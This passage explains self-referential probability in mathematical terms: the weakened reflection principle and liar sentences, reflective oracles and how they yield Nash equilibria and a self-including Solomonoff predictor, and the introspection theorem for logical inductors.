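This two-way principle allows a credence of exactly 1/2 in L, because it covers only intervals without their endpoints. But a liar sentence with the threshold 1 refutes it. Let G be true exactly when P(G) < 1, and apply the principle with a = −1 and b = 1. If P(G) < 1, the agent is certain that P(G) < 1, and so is certain of G, which means that P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, the agent is certain that P(G) < 1, and the other direction of the principle then implies that P(G) < 1. So P(G) is below 1 exactly when it equals 1,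 which is impossible.

Christiano and colleagues keep only one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Most of the converse follows from this. If the agent gives any positive credence to the statement that P(φ) lies between a and b, endpoints included, then P(φ) does lie there. If P(φ) were below a, for example, the agent would be certain that it was below a and would give the statement credence 0.

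The intervals have to be open, meaning they leave out their endpoints. If the principle also covered closed intervals, an agent with P(L) = 1/2 would be certain that P(L) is at least 1/2, and so would have to give L credence 0.

### Why such credences exist

The proof starts with a consistent theory T that doesn't mention P. A model of T is a mathematical structure in which every axiom of T is true and every other sentence of the language is either true or false. An agent's credences are coherent over T if we can distribute a total weight of 1 over the models of T so that P(φ) is the weight of the models in which φ is true. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains how to recover the weights from the credences. We go through the sentences in order, building up a theory. If the theory so far doesn't decide a sentence, we add either the sentence or its negation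 at random, with the probability P gives it conditional on what we have already added. The finished theory contains φ with probability P(φ).

For any coherent credence function P, let F(P) be the set of all coherent credence functions P′ that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b" about P. The weakened principle holds for P exactly when P belongs to F(P), which means that P assigns probability 1 to every true statement of this form about itself. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a P exists if F satisfies the theorem's conditions, so we need to check them.

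F(P) is never empty. In any model of T, we can interpret the symbol P as the actual function P. T doesn't restrict the symbol, so the result is still a model of T, and every true interval statement about P is true in it. The function P′ that assigns probability 1 to every sentence true in this model and 0 to every other sentence belongs to F(P). F(P) is also convex, because if two credence functions both assign probability 1 to a statement, so does any weighted average of them.

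The graph of F is closed because the intervals are open. Suppose the functions Pₙ converge to P, and the functions P′ₙ, each in F(Pₙ), converge to P′. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) once n is large enough. So P′ₙ assigns probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b" for all large n, and therefore so does P′. With closed intervals this step would fail, because the Pₙ(φ) could approach an endpoint from outside.

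Kakutani's theorem applies to finite-dimensional spaces, but a credence function assigns a number to each of infinitely many sentences. Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg extended the theorem to cover infinite-dimensional spaces like the space of credence functions. The extended theorem gives a P that belongs to F(P), which completes the proof. It doesn't provide a method for calculating P, and whether a program could do so is a separate question.

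The first version of the draft misstated the theorem by covering only sentences that don't contain P. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), a post that presents the result, pointed out that this version was trivial because credences of 0 and 1 would satisfy it. The proof already covered the full language, where credences of 0 and 1 don't suffice because L can have neither.

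### What the agent believes about the liar

Under the weakened principle, P(L) must be exactly 1/2. If P(L) were above 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, so it would be certain that L is false, and P(L) would be 0. If P(L) were below 1/2, the agent would be certain of that too, and P(L) would be 1.

The agent is then certain that P(L) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and it is equally certain about every smaller open interval around 1/2. But the statement that P(L) is below 1/2 is equivalent to L, so the agent gives it a credence of only 1/2.

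| Statement about the agent's credence in L | Is it true? | Credence in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| It is between 0.4 and 0.6 | yes | 1 |
| It is between 0.4999 and 0.5001 | yes | 1 |
| It is above 0.5001 | no | 0 |
| It is below 1/2 | no | 1/2 |
| It is 1/2 or more | yes | 1/2 |

A liar with threshold r gets credence r, for any r above 0 and up to 1. Yudkowsky uses a threshold of 30%. If asked for its credence in that sentence, the agent would reply that it is almost exactly 30%, with about a 30% chance of being slightly lower and a 70% chance of being slightly higher.

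The reflective agent is certain that its credence lies in every open interval containing that credence, however small, and is unsure only of the exact value, whereas the overlapping test works only if there is some distance between its thresholds.

### Why the differences have to be infinitesimal

The agent is certain that P(L) is within 1/10 of 1/2, within 1/100, within 1/1000 and so on. It also gives a credence of 1/2 to P(L) being below 1/2. If P(L) is below 1/2 and also within all of these distances, then 1/2 − P(L) is greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. No real number meets both conditions, so the difference must be infinitesimal.

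Logicians can build models that contain such numbers. The usual axioms of arithmetic are true of 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also in non-standard models, which contain additional "whole numbers" larger than all of these. If N is one of these additional numbers, 1/N is infinitesimal. No sentence in the agent's language rules these models out, so the agent can give them weight without contradicting anything it can prove.

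*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that the agent must give all of its weight to nonstandard models. The proof uses the statement G, which is true exactly when P(G) is below 1. If P(G) were below 1, the weakened principle would make the agent certain of G, so P(G) must be 1. The agent is then certain that P(G) is below 1, since this is equivalent to G. It is also certain that P(G) is above 0.9, 0.99, and every other fraction smaller than 1. Countable additivity, a rule of ordinary probability theory, implies that if each statement in a sequence has probability 1, they are all true together with probability 1. So with probability 1, P(G) is below 1 but above every ordinary fraction smaller than 1. No standard model contains such a number, so all standard models together get a weight of 0.

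The post traces this to countable additivity. If probabilities only have to add up over finitely many alternatives, all the probability can be on standard models. This weaker rule allows, for example, a lottery over all the whole numbers in which every number has probability 0, although one is certain to win. Similarly, the agent could be certain that P(L) differs from 1/2 by some ordinary positive amount, yet for each positive fraction give credence 0 to the difference being larger than that fraction. This avoids infinitesimals, but only by using a rather strange kind of probability.

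A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* suggests a more intuitive picture, in which an agent calculates an endless sequence of approximations to its credences and the symbol P stands for the whole sequence. P(L) is the ordinary number that the sequence approaches, though the approximations may stay slightly below or above it. Logical inductors make something like this picture precise, with errors that shrink over time.

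Infinitesimal errors can also affect decisions. Another commenter describes an agent choosing between two actions, A and B. B always yields 5, while A yields 10 unless a particular threshold liar is true, in which case it yields nothing. The liar's threshold is 0.1, so the agent's credence in it is 0.1, and the expected value of A should be about 9. But the weakened principle also seems to allow an agent that is certain to choose B. Its credence in choosing A is 0, so the symbol P may give A an infinitesimal probability, and the conditional probability of the liar given A is then a ratio of two infinitesimals. The principle doesn't constrain this ratio. If the ratio is above 1/2, the agent values A at less than 5 and chooses B, as it was certain it would.

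### Is this only half a theory?

Abram Demski objected in the same discussion that the one-way principle resembled older partial theories of truth. The full principle for truth is that A holds if and only if "A" is true, which the liar sentence makes contradictory. Too many sentences come out true in theories that keep only the step from A to "A is true", and too few in theories that keep only the reverse step. The one-way principle looks like a theory of the first kind, and Demski asked what would stop someone from satisfying it trivially by making the agent certain of every statement about its own credences.

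Christiano replied that coherence prevents this, since an agent can't be certain both that P(φ) is above a and that it is below a. He added that the other direction follows for closed intervals. He acknowledged that the agent believes slightly too many statements with "less than" and slightly too few with "less than or equal to". For example, the agent is certain that P(G) is below 1, although P(G) is exactly 1. Christiano was happy to accept this limitation and compared it to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons between rounded numbers.

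The reply answers the charge of triviality, because any mistake about a credence can only concern its exact value. Another reader still wanted proof that no stronger principle was possible. The liar sentences L and G provide part of that proof, since L rules out the principle for closed intervals and G rules out restoring the converse for open intervals. *How to express self-referential probability* instead restates introspection using a truth predicate.

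A further weakness is that the agent can't believe it satisfies the weakened principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a result of this kind, and G is enough to prove it for the principle as stated above. Suppose the agent gives some positive credence to the claim that its credences are coherent and satisfy the principle for all sentences and intervals. Since it is certain of G, there must be a model where both this claim and G are true, and so P(G) is below 1 in that model. By the principle, the agent in the model is certain that P(G) is below 1. By coherence it is then also certain of G, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. The agent therefore gives credence 0 to the claim, even though the claim is true.

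## Oracles that answer at random when the probability equals the threshold

The weakened reflection principle handles the threshold liar by leaving the agent unsure of the exact value of one credence. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses a similar freedom to let programs predict one another.

Their example is the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a dollar if the coins match, while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are ordinary deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever finishes. They couldn't both predict correctly by any other method either, because the loser would always have done better to switch. A device that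 solves the halting problem for ordinary programs doesn't help, because the players are now programs that call the device, and it can't in general predict those.

### The query and the two conditions

An oracle is a hypothetical device that a program can call in the middle of a calculation. Fallenstein and colleagues consider programs that can also flip biased coins, and an oracle whose own answers may be random. A query consists of a machine M and a fraction p from 0 to 1, and asks roughly whether M returns 1 with probability above p. M may itself call the same oracle. For machines that stop with probability 1 and return either 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions:

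- If M returns 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers 0.

When the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, so the oracle may answer 0, answer 1, or choose between them at random with any bias. Its answers to different calls are independent, even when a program repeats the same query.

An answer of 1 therefore guarantees that the probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 guarantees that it is at most p. The oracle's test is like an overlapping test whose two thresholds are equal, and no program can carry out such a test from approximations.

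A program with access to the oracle can approximate M's probability by repeatedly halving an interval, as Leike and colleagues do. Suppose the probability is exactly 0.5. The first query uses p = 0.5 and gets a random answer. If the answer is 1, the search moves to the interval from 0.5 to 1, gets 0 on every later query, and approaches 0.5 from above. If the first answer is 0, it approaches 0.5 from below. Either way, the error after k queries is at most 2⁻ᵏ, but the search never establishes that the probability is exactly 0.5.

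### The machine that returns the opposite answer

Let M be a machine that queries the oracle about itself with p = 0.5 and returns the opposite of the answer. A standard construction lets a program use its own source code. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

If 1 − x were above 0.5, the first condition would require x = 1, but then 1 − x would be 0. If 1 − x were below 0.5, the second condition would require x = 0, but then 1 − x would be 1. So x must be 0.5, and M returns 0 and 1 with equal probability. If M uses a threshold of 0.7 instead, the same argument gives x = 0.3, and M returns 1 with probability 0.7. The threshold liar likewise gets a credence equal to its own threshold.

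M can't cause a contradiction by calling the oracle more often. Suppose it makes the same query 1,001 times and returns the opposite of the majority answer. It can estimate x quite accurately, but x = 0.5 is still consistent, because the majority is then equally likely to be 0 or 1. If a machine makes a bounded number of calls, the probability that it returns 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities, so it has no jumps. The only jump is in the oracle's answer to the query, and it occurs at the threshold, where the oracle can answer at random.

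For a machine that returns the oracle's answer unchanged, x can consistently be 0, 0.5 or 1. The conditions therefore allow more than one oracle, just as the yoga student's situation allowed more than one credence.

### Why a consistent oracle exists

The existence proof applies Kakutani's theorem to all queries at once. It uses pairs of lists, where one list gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the other gives the probability that each machine returns 1. We make a revised pair from any such pair.

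The revised answer to the query (M, p) is 1 if M's listed probability is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if it equals p. We revise a machine's own probability by looking one step ahead in its computation. If the machine is about to flip a coin, its revised probability is the weighted average of the listed probabilities for the two states the flip can lead to. An oracle call works the same way, with the oracle's listed answer probabilities as the weights. If the machine stops, its revised probability is the 0 or 1 it returns.

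Allowing every number from 0 to 1 at p fills the jump in the oracle's answer, as it did for the liar. Kakutani's theorem then applies, so some pair of lists is one of its own permitted revisions. In that pair, each machine's probability agrees at every step with the probabilities of the states that follow. If a machine stops with probability 1, its listed probability is therefore the actual probability that it returns 1 when it uses this oracle.

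The proof also covers machines that may run forever. Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The fixed point assigns this machine some probability from 0.3 to 0.5, and the oracle answers as if the machine returned 1 with that probability.

### Choosing an action with one query

An agent can use a reflective oracle to pick the better of two actions, 0 and 1, with a single query. Let u₀ and u₁ be the utilities of the outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent builds a machine E that simulates what would happen after each action and then returns 1 with probability

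(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2.

If the outcomes are uncertain, we replace u₀ and u₁ with their expected values to get E's overall probability of returning 1. That probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. So the agent queries the oracle about E with p = 1/2 and takes the action whose number the oracle returns. For example, suppose action 0 yields 20 dollars, with a utility of 0.8, and action 1 yields 15 dollars, with a utility of 0.6. E returns 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the 20 dollars. With more actions, the agent compares each new one with the best so far.

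The oracle can answer at random only if the two actions have exactly the same expected utility, and then either choice is optimal. An agent that relied on approximations might never finish comparing two tied actions. It could avoid this by settling for an action that is nearly optimal, but an agent with the oracle can choose one that is exactly optimal.

### From choices to Nash equilibria

When several such agents interact, each agent's machine E simulates the others. This doesn't lead to an endless regress, because each simulated agent makes one oracle call and stops.

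In Matching Pennies, the first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Let s and t be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. The first player wins with probability t by showing heads and 1 − t by showing tails, so it shows heads if t is above 1/2 and tails if t is below 1/2. The second player shows heads if s is below 1/2 and tails if s is above 1/2. If t were above 1/2, s would be 1, which would make t 0. If t were below 1/2, s would be 0, which would make t 1. So t must be 1/2, and by similar reasoning s is also 1/2.

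These strategies are the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets the two conditions for their queries. In Matching Pennies, each player is indifferent between heads and tails, and the oracle's random answers determine which it plays, so the players don't need to flip coins themselves. If a game has several Nash equilibria, there is a reflective oracle for each, so the choice of oracle can determine which one the agents play.

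### Finite sets of queries and the whole oracle

A set of queries is closed if the machines in it call the oracle only on queries in the same set. If the set is also finite, and no machine makes more than B calls, Fallenstein and colleagues can turn the search for consistent answers into a game. Each query (M, p) has a main player who can choose 0 for a payoff of p, or 1 for an expected payoff equal to the probability that M returns 1. The oracle answers 1 with the same probability that this player chooses 1 at a Nash equilibrium.

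A machine can repeat a query, so the game must provide several independent samples of each answer. Each main player has B copies and B auxiliary players, whose payoffs force the copies to use the same probability as the original. With n queries, the game has n(2B + 1) players. The game for the machine that returns the opposite answer has three players. Its main player gets 0.5 for choosing 0 and 1 − x on average for choosing 1, which gives x = 0.5 again. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can also be used to find the oracle's answers, though finding equilibria can be difficult.

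This method can't produce the whole oracle because there are infinitely many queries. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable by giving a program that searches for it in stages. At stage k, the program assigns answer probabilities to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs each machine for k steps and checks whether the outputs so far violate either condition. If they don't, it tries to extend the assignment to the next query with finer rounding. If no extension works, it backtracks.

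Each proposal has only finitely many extensions, and since a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of proposals can continue forever. The program therefore revises each stage only finitely often, and its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. But nobody can tell in general whether an answer is final, because a machine may run for a million more steps and then produce an output that forces the program to backtrack.

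No program can calculate, for every query, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to within 1/3. If one could, we could build a machine T that uses the program, without calling the oracle, to estimate this probability for the query (T, 1/2). T returns 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Because T involves no randomness, it returns 1 with probability either 0 or 1, and the oracle must give the matching answer every time. But if the oracle always answers 1, the estimate is at least 2/3 and T returns 0. If the oracle always answers 0, the estimate is at most 1/3 and T returns 1, so the oracle is wrong in both cases. A machine that calls the oracle avoids this contradiction because it gets only random samples of the answer, not a guaranteed estimate of the probability.

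Other reflective oracles may not be limit-computable. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, consider a machine that never stops on any input. The conditions don't restrict what the oracle implies about this machine's output, so the answers could encode anything, including which programs stop. But an agent can't rely on its oracle to reveal which programs stop, because Leike and colleagues prove that no single machine can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle.

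### A predictor that is one of its own hypotheses

Solomonoff induction can't include itself among its hypotheses, because its predictions are only limit-computable. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, points out that adding an ordinary deterministic oracle recreates the problem at a higher level. An oracle for the halting problem makes the original predictions computable. But if the predictor also considers hypotheses that use this oracle, its new predictions can't be computed even with the oracle.

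When a machine might never produce a bit, a reflective oracle reassigns the probability of that to the outputs 0 and 1, so every machine's credences in the next bit sum to 1. A program can approximate these credences to any accuracy with the oracle's help. Leike and colleagues use this to construct a predictor that gives some weight to every machine that calls the oracle. The predictor is itself one of these machines.

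We can now return to the sequence on which Solomonoff induction failed, where each bit is the one the predictor considers less likely. Let D be a machine that asks the oracle whether the predictor's credence in a 1 is above 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. D is now one of the predictor's hypotheses, with weight 2⁻ᴸ, so the predictor gives every sequence at least 2⁻ᴸ times the probability that D gives it. The predictor's expected total loss therefore exceeds D's by at most L bits, where one bit is the loss from giving a credence of 1/2 to something certain. Whenever the predictor's credence differs from 1/2, D's output is certain and the predictor loses more than one bit, so the expected number of such occasions is less than L. So, with probability 1, the predictor's credence is exactly 1/2 from some point on, and D's bits come from the oracle's random answers.

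Kusum also shows that the predictor can learn partial patterns because it has access to its own forecasts. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern. With a reflective oracle, one of the hypotheses is a machine that copies the preceding bit at even positions and uses the predictor's own credences at odd ones. The machine and the predictor have the same losses at odd positions, so the limit on the predictor's extra loss applies entirely to the even positions. If the machine's description, including a fixed overhead, is 200 bits long, the predictor can give the correct even bit a credence of 1/2 or less at most 200 times.

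### Agents that learn about each other and themselves

A Bayesian player can learn to predict its opponents if it starts with positive credence in the strategies they actually use, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This is hard to guarantee when all the players are Bayesian, because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs and may not be among the strategies the others consider. Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem by having players consider every strategy that a machine can carry out using a fixed reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy and also the best responses of players whose beliefs range over it.

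When players know the rules of a repeated game and each tries to maximise its own expected reward, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Bayesian players who don't know the rules can fail to converge. For example, a player might believe that any departure from its current routine would end all future rewards, and so never test that belief. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts on it for a while before picking again. For any computable game and any margin of error, the probability that each player's strategy is within that margin of the best response tends to 1. The strategies are limit-computable, as Leike and colleagues had already stated in 2016. But the theorem puts no bound on how long a player takes to get close to its best response, and running the strategies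 on a real computer would add the oracle's unknown error.

A theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young seems to rule out such results. They showed that if small random real numbers are added to the payoffs in a game like Matching Pennies, exact ties have probability zero. Rational players then have no reason to randomise, and they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class contains only countably many possibilities, so it can't include arbitrary real perturbations. Within the class, the oracle can make the values of two actions exactly equal by adjusting the players' beliefs through its answers about machines that never stop. This answers the mathematical objection but also shows how much the result depends on the oracle.

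The same class helps with self-prediction. Self-AIXI values each possible next action by predicting what it would do afterward, using credences about its own policy, instead of planning its later actions. Earlier convergence results assumed that the agent's real policy was among those it considered, but gave no class of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies available with a reflective oracle form such a class. The agent's policy may be random because the oracle can settle ties between actions at random.

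These results require all the players to use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for separate agents. Suppose two drivers care only about driving on the same side of the road. One reflective oracle may lead both to drive on the left, and another may lead both to drive on the right. Each oracle is consistent, but if the drivers use different ones, they may crash. The assumption is much more natural for a single agent predicting itself.

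### An oracle for the agent's own credences

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, an agent has a single set of credences about both what it will observe and what it will do. Its own action can then be evidence about other agents. For example, an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can infer that the copy will cooperate if it does, which can give it a reason to cooperate. The agents in *Reflective Oracles* judge an action only by what it causes, so they would defect.

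The framework can use ordinary reflective oracles, but it also introduces a new kind that answers threshold questions about the agent's own credences. Given a history, a possible next bit and a fraction p, the oracle answers whether the agent's credence in that bit, given the history, is above p. If the credence equals p, the answer may be random, as with ordinary reflective oracles. The credence is an average over machines that can call this same oracle, and a fixed-point argument shows that a consistent oracle exists.

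| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the agent's own credences |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a machine never produces a bit | assigned to 0 or 1 by the oracle | left out of the average |
| Starting credences | agents can have different ones | all agents have the same ones |
| Oracle calls for each output bit | no limit | limited in advance |
| Exact planning over an infinite future | possible | impossible |

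A reflective oracle's answers about machines that never stop can influence the agent's credences. The new oracle removes this arbitrary feature. But to ensure that a consistent oracle exists, each machine must set a maximum number of oracle calls for its next bit before making any of them. This limit can be very large, but calculating the best action exactly may take infinitely many calls, even over a few future steps, so the agents have to use approximations. If they look further and further ahead while reducing their errors towards zero, they converge to an approximate equilibrium. Agents that always look the same number of steps ahead may never converge to a best response, even by the standards of their own beliefs. It is also unclear whether starting credences determine a unique oracle, so two agents with the same starting credences might get different answers about what they believe.

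## Computable beliefs that know themselves up to a shrinking error

No program can fully replace a reflective oracle, but a program can learn a lot about its own credences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that revises its credences every day, including its credences about its own credences. Its errors about itself shrink towards zero, though nobody can calculate in advance how long this takes.

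*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) presents an algorithm designed to handle logical uncertainty, uncertainty about facts that a long enough calculation would settle. One example is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it follows from arithmetic, so an agent whose credences obey the laws of probability must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real agents haven't done the calculation and need some credence in the meantime. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of an agent that faces an unfamiliar program and needs a credence that the program will cooperate before anyone has found a proof. A program's own credences are also facts of this kind. It could find them by running its own code, but it may need a credence about them before the run finishes.

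### Credences as prices

Each day, a logical inductor assigns every sentence a credence that is an exact fraction. This credence is also the price in dollars at which traders can buy or sell shares in the sentence. If the credence is 0.6, a share trades for 60 cents, and it is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A separate program, called the deductive process, keeps proving theorems. By day n it might have listed every theorem of standard arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

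A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy for each day. The strategy is a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day and gives the number of shares to buy or sell. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to write the strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³.

We value a trader's cash and shares under every assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. For example, suppose a trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents each and 10 shares of B at 30 cents each, spending 5 dollars. Once the deductive process proves "A or B", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars, even if the process never proves either sentence alone. A trader that could repeat this forever would exploit the market.

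A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. Prices can also reflect patterns before the deductive process confirms them. If a program can quickly write down a list of provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if its proof takes far longer than n days to find.

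### Why orders must vary continuously with prices

A trading strategy has to be a continuous function of the prices. In computable analysis, functions of real numbers have to be continuous because a program reads only approximations of its inputs. Here the prices are exact fractions, so a program could easily compare one with 0.5, but Garrabrant and colleagues forbid traders to act on such comparisons because otherwise no market could meet the condition.

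A sentence can be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader buys one share of it if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. If the price is 49 cents, the sentence is true, and the trader gains 51 cents. If the price is 50 cents, the sentence is false, and the trader keeps the 50 cents it received. The trader gains at least 50 cents at every possible price. There is a new such sentence every day, so a trader that waited for each bet to be settled before making the next would exploit any market.

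Traders can get close to a sharp comparison with a continuous threshold indicator, which rises from 0 to 1 over a short interval. For a credence x, a threshold y and a width δ, it equals

- 0 if x is at most y
- (x − y)/δ if x is between y and y + δ
- 1 if x is above y + δ.

With a threshold of 0.7 and a width of 0.01, the indicator for a credence of 0.704 is (0.704 − 0.7)/0.01 = 0.4. A trader meant to buy one share whenever the price is above 0.7 therefore buys 0.4 of a share at 0.704, and a whole share from 0.71 upwards. The indicator is never positive when the credence is at or below the threshold, but it is less than 1 when the credence exceeds the threshold by less than the width. Traders can use any positive width, however small.

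A continuous version of the trader above might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and change its order steadily in between. It would trade nothing at 50 cents, so it could not profit at that price.

Garrabrant and colleagues mention other ways to avoid the jump. A trader could state a range of orders it would accept at each price, so that at exactly 50 cents it would accept anything from buying a share to selling one. The same kind of repair made Kakutani's theorem apply to the map for the threshold liar. Alternatively, traders could see only random samples that come out "true" with a probability equal to the price, instead of the price itself. These samples resemble the random answers of a reflective oracle.

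### Finding the prices by search

The market has to set its prices before the traders' orders are known, but the orders depend on the prices. To deal with this, the algorithm looks for a fixed point. Suppose first that there is only one trader, and that its strategy for today orders T(p) shares when the prices are p, with a negative number meaning a sale. We adjust each price by adding the number of shares ordered, and then cut the result off at 0 and 1:

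new price = p + T(p), but no lower than 0 and no higher than 1.

This map is continuous because the strategy is, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point. At the fixed point, for each sentence, the trader either makes no trade, buys it at 1 dollar, or sells it for nothing. None of these trades can make a profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The fixed point may not be a fraction. For example, a trader that orders 1/2 − p² shares of a sentence at price p stops trading only when p is the square root of 1/2, or about 0.7071. The algorithm therefore accepts any list of fractions as prices if the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars at those prices on day n, whichever sentences are true. On day 10 the limit is about 0.00098 dollars. At a price of 0.7, this trader would buy 0.01 of a share and could gain 0.003 dollars, which is over the limit. At 0.707 it would buy about 0.00015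 of a share and could gain about 0.00004 dollars, so the algorithm can use that price.

To find such prices, the algorithm goes through all lists of fractions one by one. The search always ends because the strategy is continuous, so all prices close enough to the fixed point are acceptable, and some of them are fractions. The algorithm can check each list exactly, because a strategy mentions only finitely many sentences. That leaves finitely many combinations of true and false, and calculating the trader's gain for each takes only arithmetic with fractions. So the algorithm never has to decide whether a number it can only approximate is above or below a threshold.

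The algorithm combines all efficient traders into one. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, so the list includes every efficient trader, and it uses the first n entries on day n. It runs each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on, scaling down any order that might exceed the budget, and gives trader k with budget b a weight of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, so could the combination. But the combination can gain at most 1/2 dollar on day 1, 1/4 on day 2, and so on, so its total gain is always less than 1 dollar. Therefore, no efficient trader exploits the market.

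### The two margins of the introspection theorem

A logical inductor's prices are the output of a program, and arithmetic can describe what programs output. The inductor therefore doesn't need a special symbol for its own credences, unlike the reflective agent of Christiano and colleagues. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that sentences about the inductor's beliefs refer to its program through arithmetic. "The price of φ on day 100 is above 0.7" is then an ordinary claim about a computation, which arithmetic can prove or refute.

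The introspection theorem is about the market's credence in such claims on the same day. Take a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write quickly, and two thresholds a and b, which may change from day to day. The theorem has two margins. The first, δₙ, is a distance from the thresholds, and we can choose any positive fractions that shrink to zero, as long as a program can calculate them quickly. The second, εₙ, is the doubt that remains. For every choice of δₙ, there are values of εₙ that also shrink to zero, such that on every day n:

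- if the credence in φₙ is above a + δₙ and below b − δₙ, the credence in "the credence in φₙ is between a and b" is above 1 − εₙ
- if the credence in φₙ is at or below a − δₙ, or at or above b + δₙ, the credence in that statement is below εₙ.

Suppose that the thresholds are 0.7 and 0.9, and that on some day δₙ is 0.01 and εₙ is 0.02.

| Credence in φₙ | Is it between 0.7 and 0.9? | What the theorem guarantees about the credence in "between 0.7 and 0.9" |
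|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | no | below 0.02 |
| 0.695 | no | nothing |
| 0.704 | yes | nothing |
| 0.75 | yes | above 0.98 |

The theorem does not determine what the market believes when the credence is within 0.01 of a threshold. At 0.704, the market could be nearly certain that the statement is true, nearly certain that it is false, or anywhere in between. This region narrows on later days but never disappears.

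The proof shows how the guarantee weakens near a threshold. Let I be the continuous threshold indicator for "the credence in φₙ is above 0.7", with width δₙ, and let S be 1 if the credence really is above 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Then

I × (1 − S) = 0

on every day. If the credence is above 0.7, the second factor is zero, and if it isn't, the first is. A trader can write this combination quickly, so the market must learn to price it correctly, and I × (1 − the credence in "above 0.7") has to approach zero. Suppose this product has fallen to 0.008 and the width is 0.01. If the credence in φₙ is above 0.71, then I is 1 and the market's doubt is only 0.008. At 0.704, I is 0.4, so the doubt could be 0.02. At 0.7001, I is 0.01, and the doubt could be as high as 0.8.

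The theorem applies to a pattern that continues from day to day. It doesn't guarantee that the market correctly estimates its own credence in a particular sentence on a particular day, because the market may not have learned by then how its own program works.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the market's expected value for its own credence in φₙ approaches that credence as n grows. On day n, the market calculates the expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1 by averaging its credences that the quantity is above 0, 1/n, 2/n, and so on up to (n − 1)/n. A mistake about one of these n thresholds changes the average by at most 1/n, so the result holds even when the credence is very close to a threshold.

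### The liar "my credence today is below 0.8"

For each day n, let Lₙ be the threshold liar that is true exactly when the market's credence in Lₙ on day n is below 0.8. (These sentences also exist by the diagonal lemma.) The market's credence in Lₙ on day n converges to 0.8 as n grows.

To see why, suppose the price of Lₙ on day n were below 0.79 on infinitely many days. Lₙ would be true on each of those days, and a trader could pay less than 79 cents for a share worth 1 dollar. If the price were instead above 0.81 on infinitely many days, Lₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could sell a worthless share for more than 81 cents. In either case, a trader that used continuous threshold indicators and waited for its bets to be settled would exploit the market. The same argument works for any other distance from 0.8.

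But the price can't be 0.8 every day. Each Lₙ would then be false, and a trader could keep selling shares for 80 cents without ever paying out. So the price must fall slightly below 0.8 on many days. The market has no lasting bias that an efficient trader could exploit, so the fraction of true sentences among L₁ to Lₙ keeps coming arbitrarily close to 0.8. Among days spaced far enough apart for a trader to work out each result before the next, the fraction converges to 0.8.

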